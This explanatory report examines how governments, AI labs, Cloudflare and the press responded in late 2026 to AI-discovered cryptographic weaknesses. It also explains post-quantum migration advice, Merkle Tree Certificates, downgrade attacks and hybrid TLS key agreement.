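Suppose an insurance company uses ML-KEM on its public website and RSA on an old private network between its offices. It also has an unsigned order for new network equipment. The table applies each organisation's advice to all three. The Cloudflare column combines its reassurance of 30 November with its advice from the spring.

| System | Anthropic | Cloudflare | Trail of Bits |
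|---|---|---|---|
| Website with ML-KEM | Keep it in a hybrid and make sure staff can replace the algorithm | Leave it running | Do nothing now, and avoid hurried changes to keys or settings |
| Private network with RSA | Move it to a hybrid | Upgrade it, or send its traffic through a quantum-safe tunnel | Watch for guidance on adopting ML-KEM |
| Equipment order | Choose equipment that supports hybrids and allows a change of algorithm | Make post-quantum support a requirement | Watch for guidance before choosing a lattice algorithm |

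The website is the easy case, because nobody wanted the company to switch ML-KEM off.

The private network is harder because its old equipment may not be able to run ML-KEM at all. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, which appeared before the lattice result, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare said industries in this position can route the old traffic through quantum-safe tunnels. A newer device at each office encrypts the data again, using a post-quantum key agreement, before it leaves the building. The old machines need no changes, but the tunnel does not protect traffic inside the offices. Cloudflare sells such tunnels, but the approach also works with other suppliers' equipment.

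An insurer holds medical details that customers may want to keep private for decades, so it has good reason to set up the tunnel without waiting for a technical analysis from NIST. It can also start listing every place where it uses RSA, which requires no change to keys or settings. It will need that list whatever NIST decides.

The equipment order has the longest-lasting consequences. If the new devices last ten years and support only RSA, the company will still be using RSA in 2036, well after NIST starts to phase it out. If they support only one fixed lattice algorithm, Ryan's caution applies, and the company should wait or look for another supplier. A device that supports a hybrid and accepts new algorithms through software updates avoids both problems. The company could sign that order immediately if the contract requires the supplier to deliver the updates.

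## The joint statement by eight technology companies

Late on Wednesday 2 December 2026, eight large technology companies jointly urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography "as soon as possible". The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They were backing a warning that three US agencies had given that day about the undisclosed findings. Many people took the appeal as a reaction to the lattice result, because Anthropic had published it two days earlier.

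### Two sentences

In Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the companies "strongly support" US government guidance, which they describe as urging organisations to adopt the algorithms in NIST's post-quantum standards and to speed up the transition. They also say they are working to help organisations and governments make the transition "across the internet".

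The companies addressed organisations rather than individuals. A bank, for example, has work to do on its servers and app, but its customers cannot choose which key agreement the app uses.

The statement left out other details that anyone planning an upgrade would have wanted. The companies set no deadline, and "as soon as possible" could mean next month for a start-up and the 2030s for a hospital with many old machines. They did not list the affected algorithms, so an insurance company with RSA on its private network could not tell whether to upgrade that network before a system using elliptic curves. They also did not report their progress on their own upgrades, which would have shown whether they were following their own advice. Nor did they mention the hybrids that Anthropic had recommended on Monday.

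The statement is probably so short because eight companies, several of them competitors, had to agree on every word, and because the findings behind the warning were secret. It works as an endorsement but doesn't give engineers a plan.

### The warning they endorsed

In the online text, the words "guidance issued" link to a joint statement by the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In the copy posted by the NSA, the agencies say that American AI companies recently disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it.

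The agencies said that they had consulted these companies and that recent advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly because the models are improving fast.

Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses, advised the government on how serious they were, and then publicly endorsed the government's conclusion, so their signatures are not independent evidence about the danger. It is unclear whether all of the other signatories knew what the findings were.

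On the same day, the NSA issued a separate and more alarming notice, telling people who run or supply the government's classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems* (Shao, 2026) quoted the agency as saying that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

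The difference in tone makes sense given their different readers. The NSA noted that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic, which threatens military secrets that must be kept for a long time far more than a shop's card payments.

The NSA also published technical guidance, mainly for those sensitive networks. Matishak and Martin reported that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved for these networks, including some that are common on websites. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. For systems that cannot upgrade yet, it suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap.

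The US government had set deadlines for post-quantum cryptography before the AI companies' discoveries became public. In June, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the most important systems to have post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish everything else. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, was still surprised by the NSA's December warning. He said such a warning from the agency was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

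### Whether Claude's paper was the cause

On 2 December, people could reasonably suspect that the agencies meant the lattice result. Anthropic had given the US government its drafts in November, and the agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The phrase "currently in use" did not rule out the lattice result, because ML-KEM is also in use. Matishak and Martin wrote that day that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research.

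There were already some clues that the eight companies were not reacting to an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM. The NSA spoke of several companies, but only Anthropic had published the lattice papers, and the NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The eight companies also urged everyone to adopt ML-KEM, which would have been a strange response to such an attack.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) clarified this the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of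 the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

The NCSC had also dealt with the two matters separately. In a statement about the lattice research, Whitehouse had already recommended cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm quickly with another. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) followed up on that advice.

The NCSC got its information from the Americans, so its account is not fully independent. Better evidence came on 5 December in a joint statement from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the companies that had found the weaknesses. They said that on 2 December the government had been referring to their discoveries, which were "unrelated" to the lattice papers. The warning that the eight companies had endorsed was therefore about the undisclosed findings.

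The lattice result may still have mattered as background, because the agencies based their argument partly on the general ability of new models to solve hard mathematical problems. The result is a good public example of this.

### How press accounts joined the two

Much of the confusion came from how reporters ordered events. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) wrote that the advisory "follows research released Monday by AI company Anthropic". The chronology is correct, but the article then described the lattice research at length, and a reader could easily conclude that the research had caused the advisory.

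CRN, a trade magazine for companies that resell technology, went further and presented the paper as the cause of the government and industry responses. Alspach (2026), in *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*, wrote of "the disclosures by Anthropic and the resulting responses from government and tech giants".

Deutscher (2026), in *Tech giants, AI labs back push to accelerate post-quantum cryptography adoption*, explained correctly that Anthropic's method cannot break ML-KEM or ML-DSA as people use them. She also suggested that Anthropic's discoveries had caught cryptocurrency investors' attention, and mentioned that day's fall in bitcoin. Bitcoin does not use lattices, and its price had held up fairly well when the papers appeared.

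Other outlets were more accurate. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) gave the right cause in its headline. Shao's headline mentioned the lattice papers, but she treated the agencies' warning and Anthropic's papers as separate events and acknowledged that the messages were confusing.

The agencies had announced discoveries that they would not describe, while Anthropic had just published one that anybody could read about, so reporters mistakenly assumed that the companies were responding to Anthropic's. A manager who believes that eight companies are reacting to an attack on lattice cryptography may put off adopting ML-KEM, which is the opposite of what the companies asked for.

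### "Do not ignore this"

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said much more than was in the statement his company had signed. On 2 December he wrote on X: "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he also said Cloudflare had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal", and that he could not give all the details yet. When another user asked which systems might be at risk, Prince replied that people should "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

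Prince told people what to assume when planning, but he did not say that the findings affected both methods. Someone who knew nothing about the undisclosed findings could have given the same advice because of quantum computers. Many readers nonetheless took his statement as a leak.

Other users objected that the US agencies had just denied an "immediate and widespread threat". Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also urged calm. According to Soghoian, Joyce thought people were reading too much into the advisories and saw the upgrade as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

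| Who | On the danger | On the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, to operators of classified and military networks | A "significant threat", together with quantum computing | Accelerate immediately |
| Three US agencies, to industry and government | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade quickly |
| Eight companies, to organisations | No description | Move as soon as possible |
| Prince | "A big deal" | Urgent, for anything with RSA or elliptic curves |
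| Joyce | People are over-reading the advisories | A strategic priority |
| NCSC | "No immediate threat" | Meet the existing deadlines |

These positions differ less than they seem to, because replacing cryptography can be urgent even when an attack is years away. Suppose a large bank needs four years to replace its older cryptography. If a practical attack is six years away, the bank must start within two years. If the attack is three years away, the bank would finish a year too late even if it started now. Few people, if any, can say which case is more realistic.

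Taken literally, the agencies' wording also means that a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets, or become widespread later. Whitehouse said more plainly that there was no immediate threat at all, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that the public "should not worry about their bank account security". The customer in the café had good reason to trust his statement over a worrying post on X.

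Prince was right to want organisations to start, but he gave them little guidance on how fast to move. An administrator could read his post as a reason to order a review in January or to change the server's settings that night. Soghoian worried about the second response. He compared a panicked upgrade to doing the year-2000 computer repairs without the years of planning and testing. Such an upgrade would cost more and could take important systems offline. Joyce's description is more useful because a manager who reads it would know to budget for the work and do it carefully.

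Prince also suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name than "post-quantum". That name is misleading, because cryptographers designed the new standards to resist quantum computers, and no design can guarantee that an AI model will never find a weakness in the mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI later gave a more modest reason for switching: the new standards rely on different mathematics, which does not share the weaknesses they had found.

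### Earlier appeals

Some of the joint statement's advice repeated what the companies had already said. Cloudflare had told businesses in April to make post-quantum support a condition of purchase. Anthropic had recommended continuing the upgrade on 30 November, two days before it signed the statement.

Several of the signatories had also joined a larger appeal on 27 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. They asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and set higher security standards for whatever it buys or builds. They also wanted AI companies to give defenders access to their most capable models during major incidents.

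The August letter dealt with AI-assisted hacking in general. A hacker who uses AI to find a bug in a water company's software does not need to break any encryption, so replacing RSA would not stop the attack. The letter was therefore an earlier call for better security, but not for this particular upgrade. Axios pointed out that its signatories had made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments, a weakness that the joint statement shares.

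The December statement was new because the companies could cite a government warning about actual discoveries. Until then, the usual case for upgrading had rested on quantum computers, and a sceptical finance director could reply that such machines might never arrive. Whitehouse rejected that argument on 3 December. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. But he said that some people had treated the dates as more optional than the agency intended, and that they "aren't optional".

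### Resellers and business customers

Many businesses rely on resellers to advise them on what security equipment to buy and often to set it up. Gary Brickhouse, the security chief of the reseller GuidePoint, told Alspach that the news was "a stark reminder" and that security staff should be thinking about the upgrade now. He saw Anthropic's disclosure in particular as a reminder to people who are "tied up with AI right now".

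Brickhouse was concerned that the same small team at an insurance company might have to deal with AI-assisted attacks, check the staff's new AI tools and replace the cryptography. The first two jobs are more pressing, so the third is easy to postpone. CRN had reported in September that many experts expected the transition to take most organisations several years.

Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology, another large reseller, said that customers were no longer asking whether to prepare and now wanted to plan for "long-term cryptographic resilience". He said this in an interview before the joint statement, so his remark shows that interest was already growing but not how customers reacted to the statement.

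People at two security companies described what the warning meant for businesses. Muhammad Yahya Patel of Huntress told Deutscher that the American and British agencies wanted organisations to start now, especially on older systems that are hard to update, but were not claiming that current encryption was broken. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace thought the attention would bring the subject back to executives and boards, who tend to prioritise more immediate threats.

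All four people work for companies that sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers take an interest. They were fairly restrained, though, and Patel's reading matches the agencies' own words. Their comments are mostly sellers' impressions of what customers are thinking, and give little evidence of how many businesses approved a budget or brought a deadline forward.

The statement would probably have been most useful to the insurance company in a budget meeting, where a security manager could show the directors a page signed by the firms that supply their phones, cloud servers and office software. The NSA's notice would have helped with the unsigned equipment order, because in it the agency warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement" later. The manager would not have learned from either document how to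 upgrade the old private network.

### The request to pause research

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it, and had made the request before the rumours about RSA began. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the report at the time.

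If the report is right, the government wanted the public to upgrade faster and two of the companies supporting that upgrade to slow their own research. These requests are consistent because each month without a better attack gives organisations another month to replace the older methods, provided that nobody else makes the same discovery.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on 5 December. They said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public".

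The companies also said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A bank can fix a programming mistake in its app and keep the same cryptography, but a weakness in the mathematics is there even when the software is written perfectly. This is why the companies told people to move to methods built on different mathematics.

This statement added some details that the eight companies had left out. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and would finish the critical ones earlier. Cloudflare had already set itself a 2027 deadline. Customers could now compare what three of the eight signatories had said with what they planned to do, but Anthropic and OpenAI still did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of their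 discoveries.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. That reading seems fair, but it depends on trusting the companies and the government, because outsiders cannot examine the findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research and did not announce a pause. They argued that they need to know what their models can do before releasing them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who holds that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

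Their own experience supports her, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and a third group with a strong enough model might do the same. But both companies used models that nobody outside can use yet, and rivals may need some time to catch up. Restricting access to the findings could delay them further. Anthropic and OpenAI did restrict access, and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

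VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. According to him, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The labs had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He wrote that the administration had asked the labs to pause, that it was unclear whether all of them had, and that the public warning had come sooner than the companies expected.

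Reuters published a more definite report the same day. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that Google had nearly halted its cryptography research in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. OpenAI had paused as well. If these accounts were accurate, Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly defending a kind of research they had paused themselves. Anthropic might still have been able to publish lattice results it had already obtained.

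Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) also carried the Reuters report, which said that the NSA was considering lasting rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work might need security clearances, and the agency would see significant findings first. The rules could also limit how commercial users use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. Soghoian thinks that telling the labs to stop is unwise and will not work. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government in public.

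## Cloudflare's decision to finish its upgrade by 2027

On 3 December, the day after it signed the joint statement, Cloudflare announced that it would be fully post-quantum in 2027 instead of 2029, under a programme it named Project Quantum Leap. Deutscher gave the target as the end of 2027. The eight companies that signed the statement had asked everyone to hurry without naming a date, so the announcement was an early sign of how quickly one of them thought the work should be done.

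### From 2029 to 2027

Cloudflare had chosen the 2029 date only eight months earlier, in April, after Google announced a much better quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves and Oratomic published its low estimate of the qubits needed (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare was still working towards 2029 on 29 September, when it published *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026), so whatever changed its mind probably happened in the next nine weeks.

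Cloudflare explained in its summary that "AI-accelerated research" had made the move even more urgent. El Folio's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 toda su seguridad poscuántica* (2026) also listed the US agencies' warning and the need to strengthen identity checks as well as encryption.

The lattice result was probably not the main reason for Cloudflare's decision. Cloudflare had said publicly on 30 November that post-quantum cryptography was still safe, and its plan relies on the lattice-based standards. Matthew Prince also said that Cloudflare's confidential briefing was not about Anthropic's lattice research, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026).

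Cloudflare therefore knew at least something about the undisclosed findings when it set its new date. That makes the date more informative than "as soon as possible", but it is weak evidence of how serious the findings are, because Cloudflare sells post-quantum services and benefits from appearing to upgrade early.

| Part of the upgrade | Plan in April 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
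| Signatures between Cloudflare and customers' own servers | Mid-2026 | Supported |
| Signatures between visitors and Cloudflare | Mid-2027 | Ready to issue new certificates by the end of March 2027 |
| Cloudflare One, its service for private company networks | Early 2028 | By the end of 2027, with everything else |
| All products and internal systems | 2029 | End of 2027 |

Cloudflare's March date predates the December news. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reported on 30 September that Cloudflare would start issuing the new certificates in the first quarter of 2027. The bigger change is that work Cloudflare had spread over 2028 and 2029 now has to fit into 2027.

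In April, Cloudflare argued that upgrading signatures takes an organisation years, not months, but it has now given itself about thirteen months. It has a head start because it began preparing in 2019, and it had already announced one finished step in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*. It has also built CryptoLabe, an internal AI tool that searches its code for cryptography and shows which other software depends on it. Cloudflare warned in April that its milestones might change, and the new ones leave much less room for delays.

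### What the 73% leaves out

Cloudflare says that 73% of human connections to its network use post-quantum key agreement, up from over 65% in April, a gain of about one percentage point a month. At that pace, the figure would not reach 100% until early 2029, and the last few points may come more slowly because they depend on people replacing old devices. Cloudflare can finish its own upgrade in 2027, but it does not control whether visitors' browsers support ML-KEM.

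The figure also covers only one part of securing a connection. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) explained that those connections still use older certificates to prove a website's identity.

Suppose the bank's website runs through Cloudflare and the customer in the café visits it with an up-to-date browser. ML-KEM protects the key agreement, but a criminal who could forge the certificate's older signatures could still pose as the bank, and the browser would set up an encrypted connection to the criminal instead.

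Cloudflare gets the customer's balance over a second connection, to the bank's own server, which engineers call the origin. The 73% figure does not count this second connection, and the connection's security depends partly on the bank.

### Why larger signatures are a problem

The most common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes. An ML-DSA-44 signature, from the smallest version of ML-DSA, is 2,420 bytes, about 38 times as large. Public keys grow from 64 bytes to 1,312.

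A couple of extra kilobytes would hardly matter if the server sent only one signature. But Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) counted five signatures and two public keys in a typical connection:

- The server signs the exchange to show that it holds the website's private key.
- A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a website, signs the website's certificate.
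- The authority often uses a fairly new key that browsers do not know yet, so the server sends a second certificate for that key, signed with an older one.
- Two public logs each add a signature to show that they have recorded the certificate, so that website owners can spot certificates issued by mistake.

The two public keys are the server's own and the authority's newer one. The seven items total 448 bytes if they all use the common elliptic curve, and 14,724 bytes if they all use ML-DSA-44. The server has to send them before the page can start to load.

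ISRG, the non-profit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, objected that larger exchanges would slow every connection to protect against a threat that had not materialised. Cloudflare made a similar point in 2025, saying that post-quantum certificates bring no security benefit until a capable quantum computer exists.

That argument assumes that only a quantum computer can break the older signatures. The undisclosed findings make this assumption less safe, although the public does not know whether any of them affect certificates.

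### How Merkle Tree Certificates save space

Cloudflare's solution is the Merkle Tree Certificate, a new kind of certificate it is developing with Google and others. One signature by the certificate authority covers a batch of websites, and browsers can download that signature in advance. The method relies on hashes, which change completely if anyone alters the text behind them.

A simplified batch might contain four websites: the bank, a bakery, a school and a newspaper.

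1. The authority checks that each owner controls the website's name. It then writes a certificate for each one, containing the name and the public key, but does not sign it.
2. The authority hashes each certificate. It joins the bank's hash to the bakery's and hashes the pair, and does the same for the school and the newspaper. Finally, it hashes those two results together. The last hash, called the tree head, depends on all four certificates.
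3. The authority signs the tree head once.
4. The browser maker sends signed tree heads to people's browsers in the background, before anyone visits the bank.
5. When the customer opens the bank's website, the browser tells the server which tree heads it has. The server sends the bank's certificate with two hashes: the bakery's, and the combined one for the school and the newspaper.
6. The browser hashes the bank's certificate and combines the result with the two hashes in the same order as the authority did. If it arrives at the signed tree head, the certificate is genuine. If a criminal has changed even one character, the result will not match.

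The server still has to sign the exchange itself, because the certificate is public and anyone could copy it. Only the bank's server (or Cloudflare, acting for the bank) has the matching private key needed to sign.

The method works well for large batches because doubling the number of certificates adds only one hash to what the server sends. A tree with a million certificates needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With one ML-DSA-44 signature and one public key, the total is about 4,400 bytes instead of 14,700.

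This is still about ten times the 448 bytes of the elliptic-curve version. Cloudflare expected Merkle Tree Certificates to make the exchange even smaller than it is today, but the test certificate it published in 2025 contained an elliptic-curve key. Switching to ML-DSA will cancel some or all of that saving. Real connections also carry other data, such as names and dates, so customers would notice a smaller difference than these totals suggest.

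The small version works only if the browser has a recent tree head. Cloudflare expected the certificates to last about a week, so a laptop that has been switched off for two weeks would not have the right tree head. The server would then send a larger certificate that the browser can check without one. A new website that needs a certificate immediately would also start with the larger kind. Cloudflare says it has completed a trial with Google's Chrome browser, which was partly meant to find out how often the larger certificate is needed.

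A better attack on lattices would not affect the tree, which uses only hashes. But if the signatures on the tree head and on the exchange used ML-DSA, they would need replacing.

### Waiting for browsers to accept the certificates

Cloudflare cannot complete this part of the upgrade alone, because a browser accepts a certificate only if the browser's maker trusts the issuer. Zorz reported that Cloudflare's applications to become a trusted authority with Google's Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were all pending at the end of September. Cloudflare had also agreed to buy established root keys from the certificate authority GlobalSign, so that phones that no longer get updates would accept Cloudflare's conventional certificates.

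Chrome must approve the new certificates separately. Encryption Consulting, an advisory firm, expected Google to start its process for admitting certificate authorities around the third quarter of 2027. DigiCert (2026), which issues certificates, reported that Google planned to finish its new list of trusted authorities by late 2027. If Google keeps to those dates, Cloudflare could be ready in March and still wait six months or more before Chrome fully trusts its new certificates. Google may speed up after signing the joint statement, but Cloudflare's March deadline does not require it to.

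Websites that do not use Cloudflare will need another issuer. Let's Encrypt, which serves more than 500 million websites, chose Merkle Tree Certificates in June and aims to have them ready for regular use in 2027.

### Downgrade attacks

Even after the bank has a post-quantum certificate, browsers will have to keep accepting older ones, because many websites will have nothing else. A criminal who can forge elliptic-curve signatures could therefore intercept the customer's connection and present a forged certificate of the older kind. The browser would accept it, because it has no way to check whether the real bank has a post-quantum one. This is called a downgrade attack, because it makes the browser use the older protection instead of the new one.

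Cloudflare generally recommends turning off the older methods. A company can do this on a private network where it controls every device, but a public website that did so would shut out visitors with old browsers. For the web, Cloudflare suggests "PQ HSTS", named after HSTS, an existing rule by which a website tells browsers never to connect without encryption. A browser that had visited a site before would then accept only a post-quantum certificate from it. Cloudflare thinks the public certificate logs could also help.

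Key agreement has a similar weakness. Goldberg and Voci of Cloudflare warned in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that a system which supports ML-KEM but still allows older methods remains open to downgrades. They compared this to SSLv3, an old encryption protocol that many servers kept for compatibility after researchers showed in 2014 how to attack it. It took years to switch it off everywhere.

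Goldberg and Voci also criticised the US government for ordering agencies to "transition" without defining the word. It could mean that a system supports the new methods, prefers them or refuses everything else. Cloudflare's promise to be "fully post-quantum" is ambiguous in the same way. If the company keeps serving people with old browsers, it probably cannot refuse all connections that use older methods in 2027.

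After switching off the old methods, organisations also have to replace any passwords and access tokens that people sent over the older connections, because someone may have recorded that traffic.

### What website owners, visitors and suppliers have to do

Cloudflare will upgrade visitors' connections to the websites that run through it, so the owners of those websites have little to do for that part. Zorz reported that owners will be able to manage old and new certificates in one system, and that Cloudflare will not force them to switch on a particular day.

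The connection to the owner's own server needs more attention. Cloudflare supports post-quantum key agreement and signatures there, but the server has to support them too, so the bank's administrators would have to update the server's software and install a suitable certificate. They can check part of their progress in Cloudflare's traffic reports, which since September have shown customers whether connections to their domain use post-quantum encryption, as Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) explained. Cloudflare also recommends automating certificate renewal, which makes later certificate changes much easier.

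Visitors only need to keep their browsers up to date. They cannot install a certificate for the bank, and they should notice no difference after the upgrade.

Cloudflare demands more of its own suppliers. According to GeekRadar, it will require critical vendors to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography. Otherwise, a payroll company that holds Cloudflare's staff records could expose them however well Cloudflare protects its own network. Cloudflare gives other organisations similar purchasing advice, and Goldberg and Voci added that suppliers should not charge extra and should have a plan for signatures.

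Some suppliers will find this much easier than others. According to Goldberg and Voci, the US government lists post-quantum web browsers, cloud platforms and messaging software as widely available, and tells organisations to buy only post-quantum products in those categories. It lists routers, email servers, databases and the systems that issue certificates as still in transition. A customer can reasonably reject a cloud service without ML-KEM today, but may have to accept a router manufacturer's promise to add it later.

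### How the deadline compares

| Who | Deadline | When it was set or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier | Brought forward on 5 December |
| Cloudflare, for all products and internal systems | End of 2027 | Brought forward from 2029 on 3 December |
| Google, for its own upgrade | 2029 | Spring 2026 |
| US agencies, for their most sensitive systems | End of 2030 for key agreement, end of 2031 for signatures | June 2026 |
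| US government contractors | End of 2030, under rules still to be written | June 2026 |
| US national security systems | Between 2030 and 2033 | 2022, but the NSA told operators on 2 December to accelerate immediately |
| NIST, for phasing out RSA and elliptic curves | After 2030 | October 2026, but NIST promised a faster timetable on 3 December |

The joint statement did not commit the other four signatories, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle, to any date.

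Anthropic and OpenAI have the earliest deadline, but it covers only their own systems. Cloudflare has also promised to upgrade products that millions of websites use, and it needs the cooperation of browser makers to do so.

All three companies that brought their dates forward knew something about the undisclosed findings, and that may have persuaded them to hurry. They may also find it easier to move fast, since none of them supports as many decades-old products as Microsoft or Oracle.

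The government's dates are three or four years later than Cloudflare's, partly because agencies have to replace old equipment and wait for their suppliers. The NSA's advice of 2 December was mostly about preparing for that work. YAC News reported that the agency told administrators to list every algorithm their systems use, reissue certificates that rely on outdated methods, and move servers to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. Moving to TLS 1.3 is a sensible first step because web servers need it before they can use ML-KEM.

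## Whether combining old and new encryption answers the result

Two days after saying it had less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, Anthropic joined seven other companies in urging organisations to adopt them. A manager at the insurance company could reasonably ask why anyone would rush to adopt algorithms just after doubts about them had emerged.

Membrey (2026) answered that question for *Fortune*'s business readers in *AI and encryption*. Pete Membrey is chief research officer at ExpressVPN, which sells encrypted connections between customers' devices and its servers. The company already uses post-quantum encryption for those connections, so it benefits when readers worry about older encryption. Membrey wrote that rushing to adopt post-quantum encryption after doubting it "can look like a contradiction" but is not one, because the new methods are only less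 certain than people had hoped, while the old ones are sure to fail once a big enough quantum computer exists. The advice in the subheading was to switch now without trusting the new encryption alone. People usually do both by using a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one.

### Why doubts about ML-KEM do not favour RSA

Nobody disputes that a large quantum computer would break the older methods, but people disagree about when one will exist. Membrey pointed out that researchers' estimates of the number of qubits needed to break 2,048-bit RSA have fallen from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and under a million in 2025. The best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits. He also cited this year's Global Risk Institute survey, in which experts' average estimate of the chance that a large enough machine will exist within ten years was between 28% and 49%.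 He summed this up as "up to an almost 50-50 chance", which reflects only the top of the range.

Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break older encryption may not keep falling so fast. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that Samuel Jaques of the University of Waterloo expects superconducting machines, the kind Google has mainly pursued, to need more than 242,000 qubits to break RSA-2048. Oratomic's figure of 10,000 qubits was for breaking an elliptic curve.

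The new encryption methods remain unbroken at the sizes people use. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quoted an MIT cryptographer who said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". Membrey accepted that the encryption is not broken but wrote that the week "showed it could be". That goes too far, because nobody yet knows whether the attack can work at real sizes. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wrote more carefully that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a standard built on it.

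Waiting also lets eavesdroppers record more traffic. Membrey cites a merger, a patient's history and a journalist's source as examples of information that must stay secret for ten years.

Together these points justify adding ML-KEM even for someone who seriously doubts it. Suppose the manager thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will break ML-KEM within twenty years. If the company uses only elliptic curves, a large quantum computer would expose everything it has sent, whereas if it uses both methods, the attacker would also have to break ML-KEM. The argument does not require the company to give up elliptic curves.

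### How a hybrid makes one key from two

Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *RFC 10024*, define three hybrids for TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. One of them joins ML-KEM-768, the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes, to X25519, an elliptic-curve key agreement from 2006. When the customer in the café opens the banking app, it works like this:

1. The phone creates a fresh ML-KEM key pair and a fresh private number for X25519. It sends the bank the ML-KEM public key (1,184 bytes) and an X25519 value computed from the private number (32 bytes), which makes 1,216 bytes.
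2. The server uses the ML-KEM public key to wrap a secret (1,088 bytes) and adds its own X25519 value (32 bytes). It sends back 1,120 bytes.
3. The phone unwraps the ML-KEM secret, and both sides work out the X25519 secret. Each side now holds the same two secrets of 32 bytes.
4. Both sides join the secrets end to end, making 64 bytes, and put them through a series of hashes together with a record of the exchange. The results include the AES keys that encrypt the account balance.

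An attacker who learns one of the two secrets still has to find the other. Guessing it would take up to 2^256 attempts, and a nearly correct guess doesn't help because one wrong bit gives completely different AES keys.

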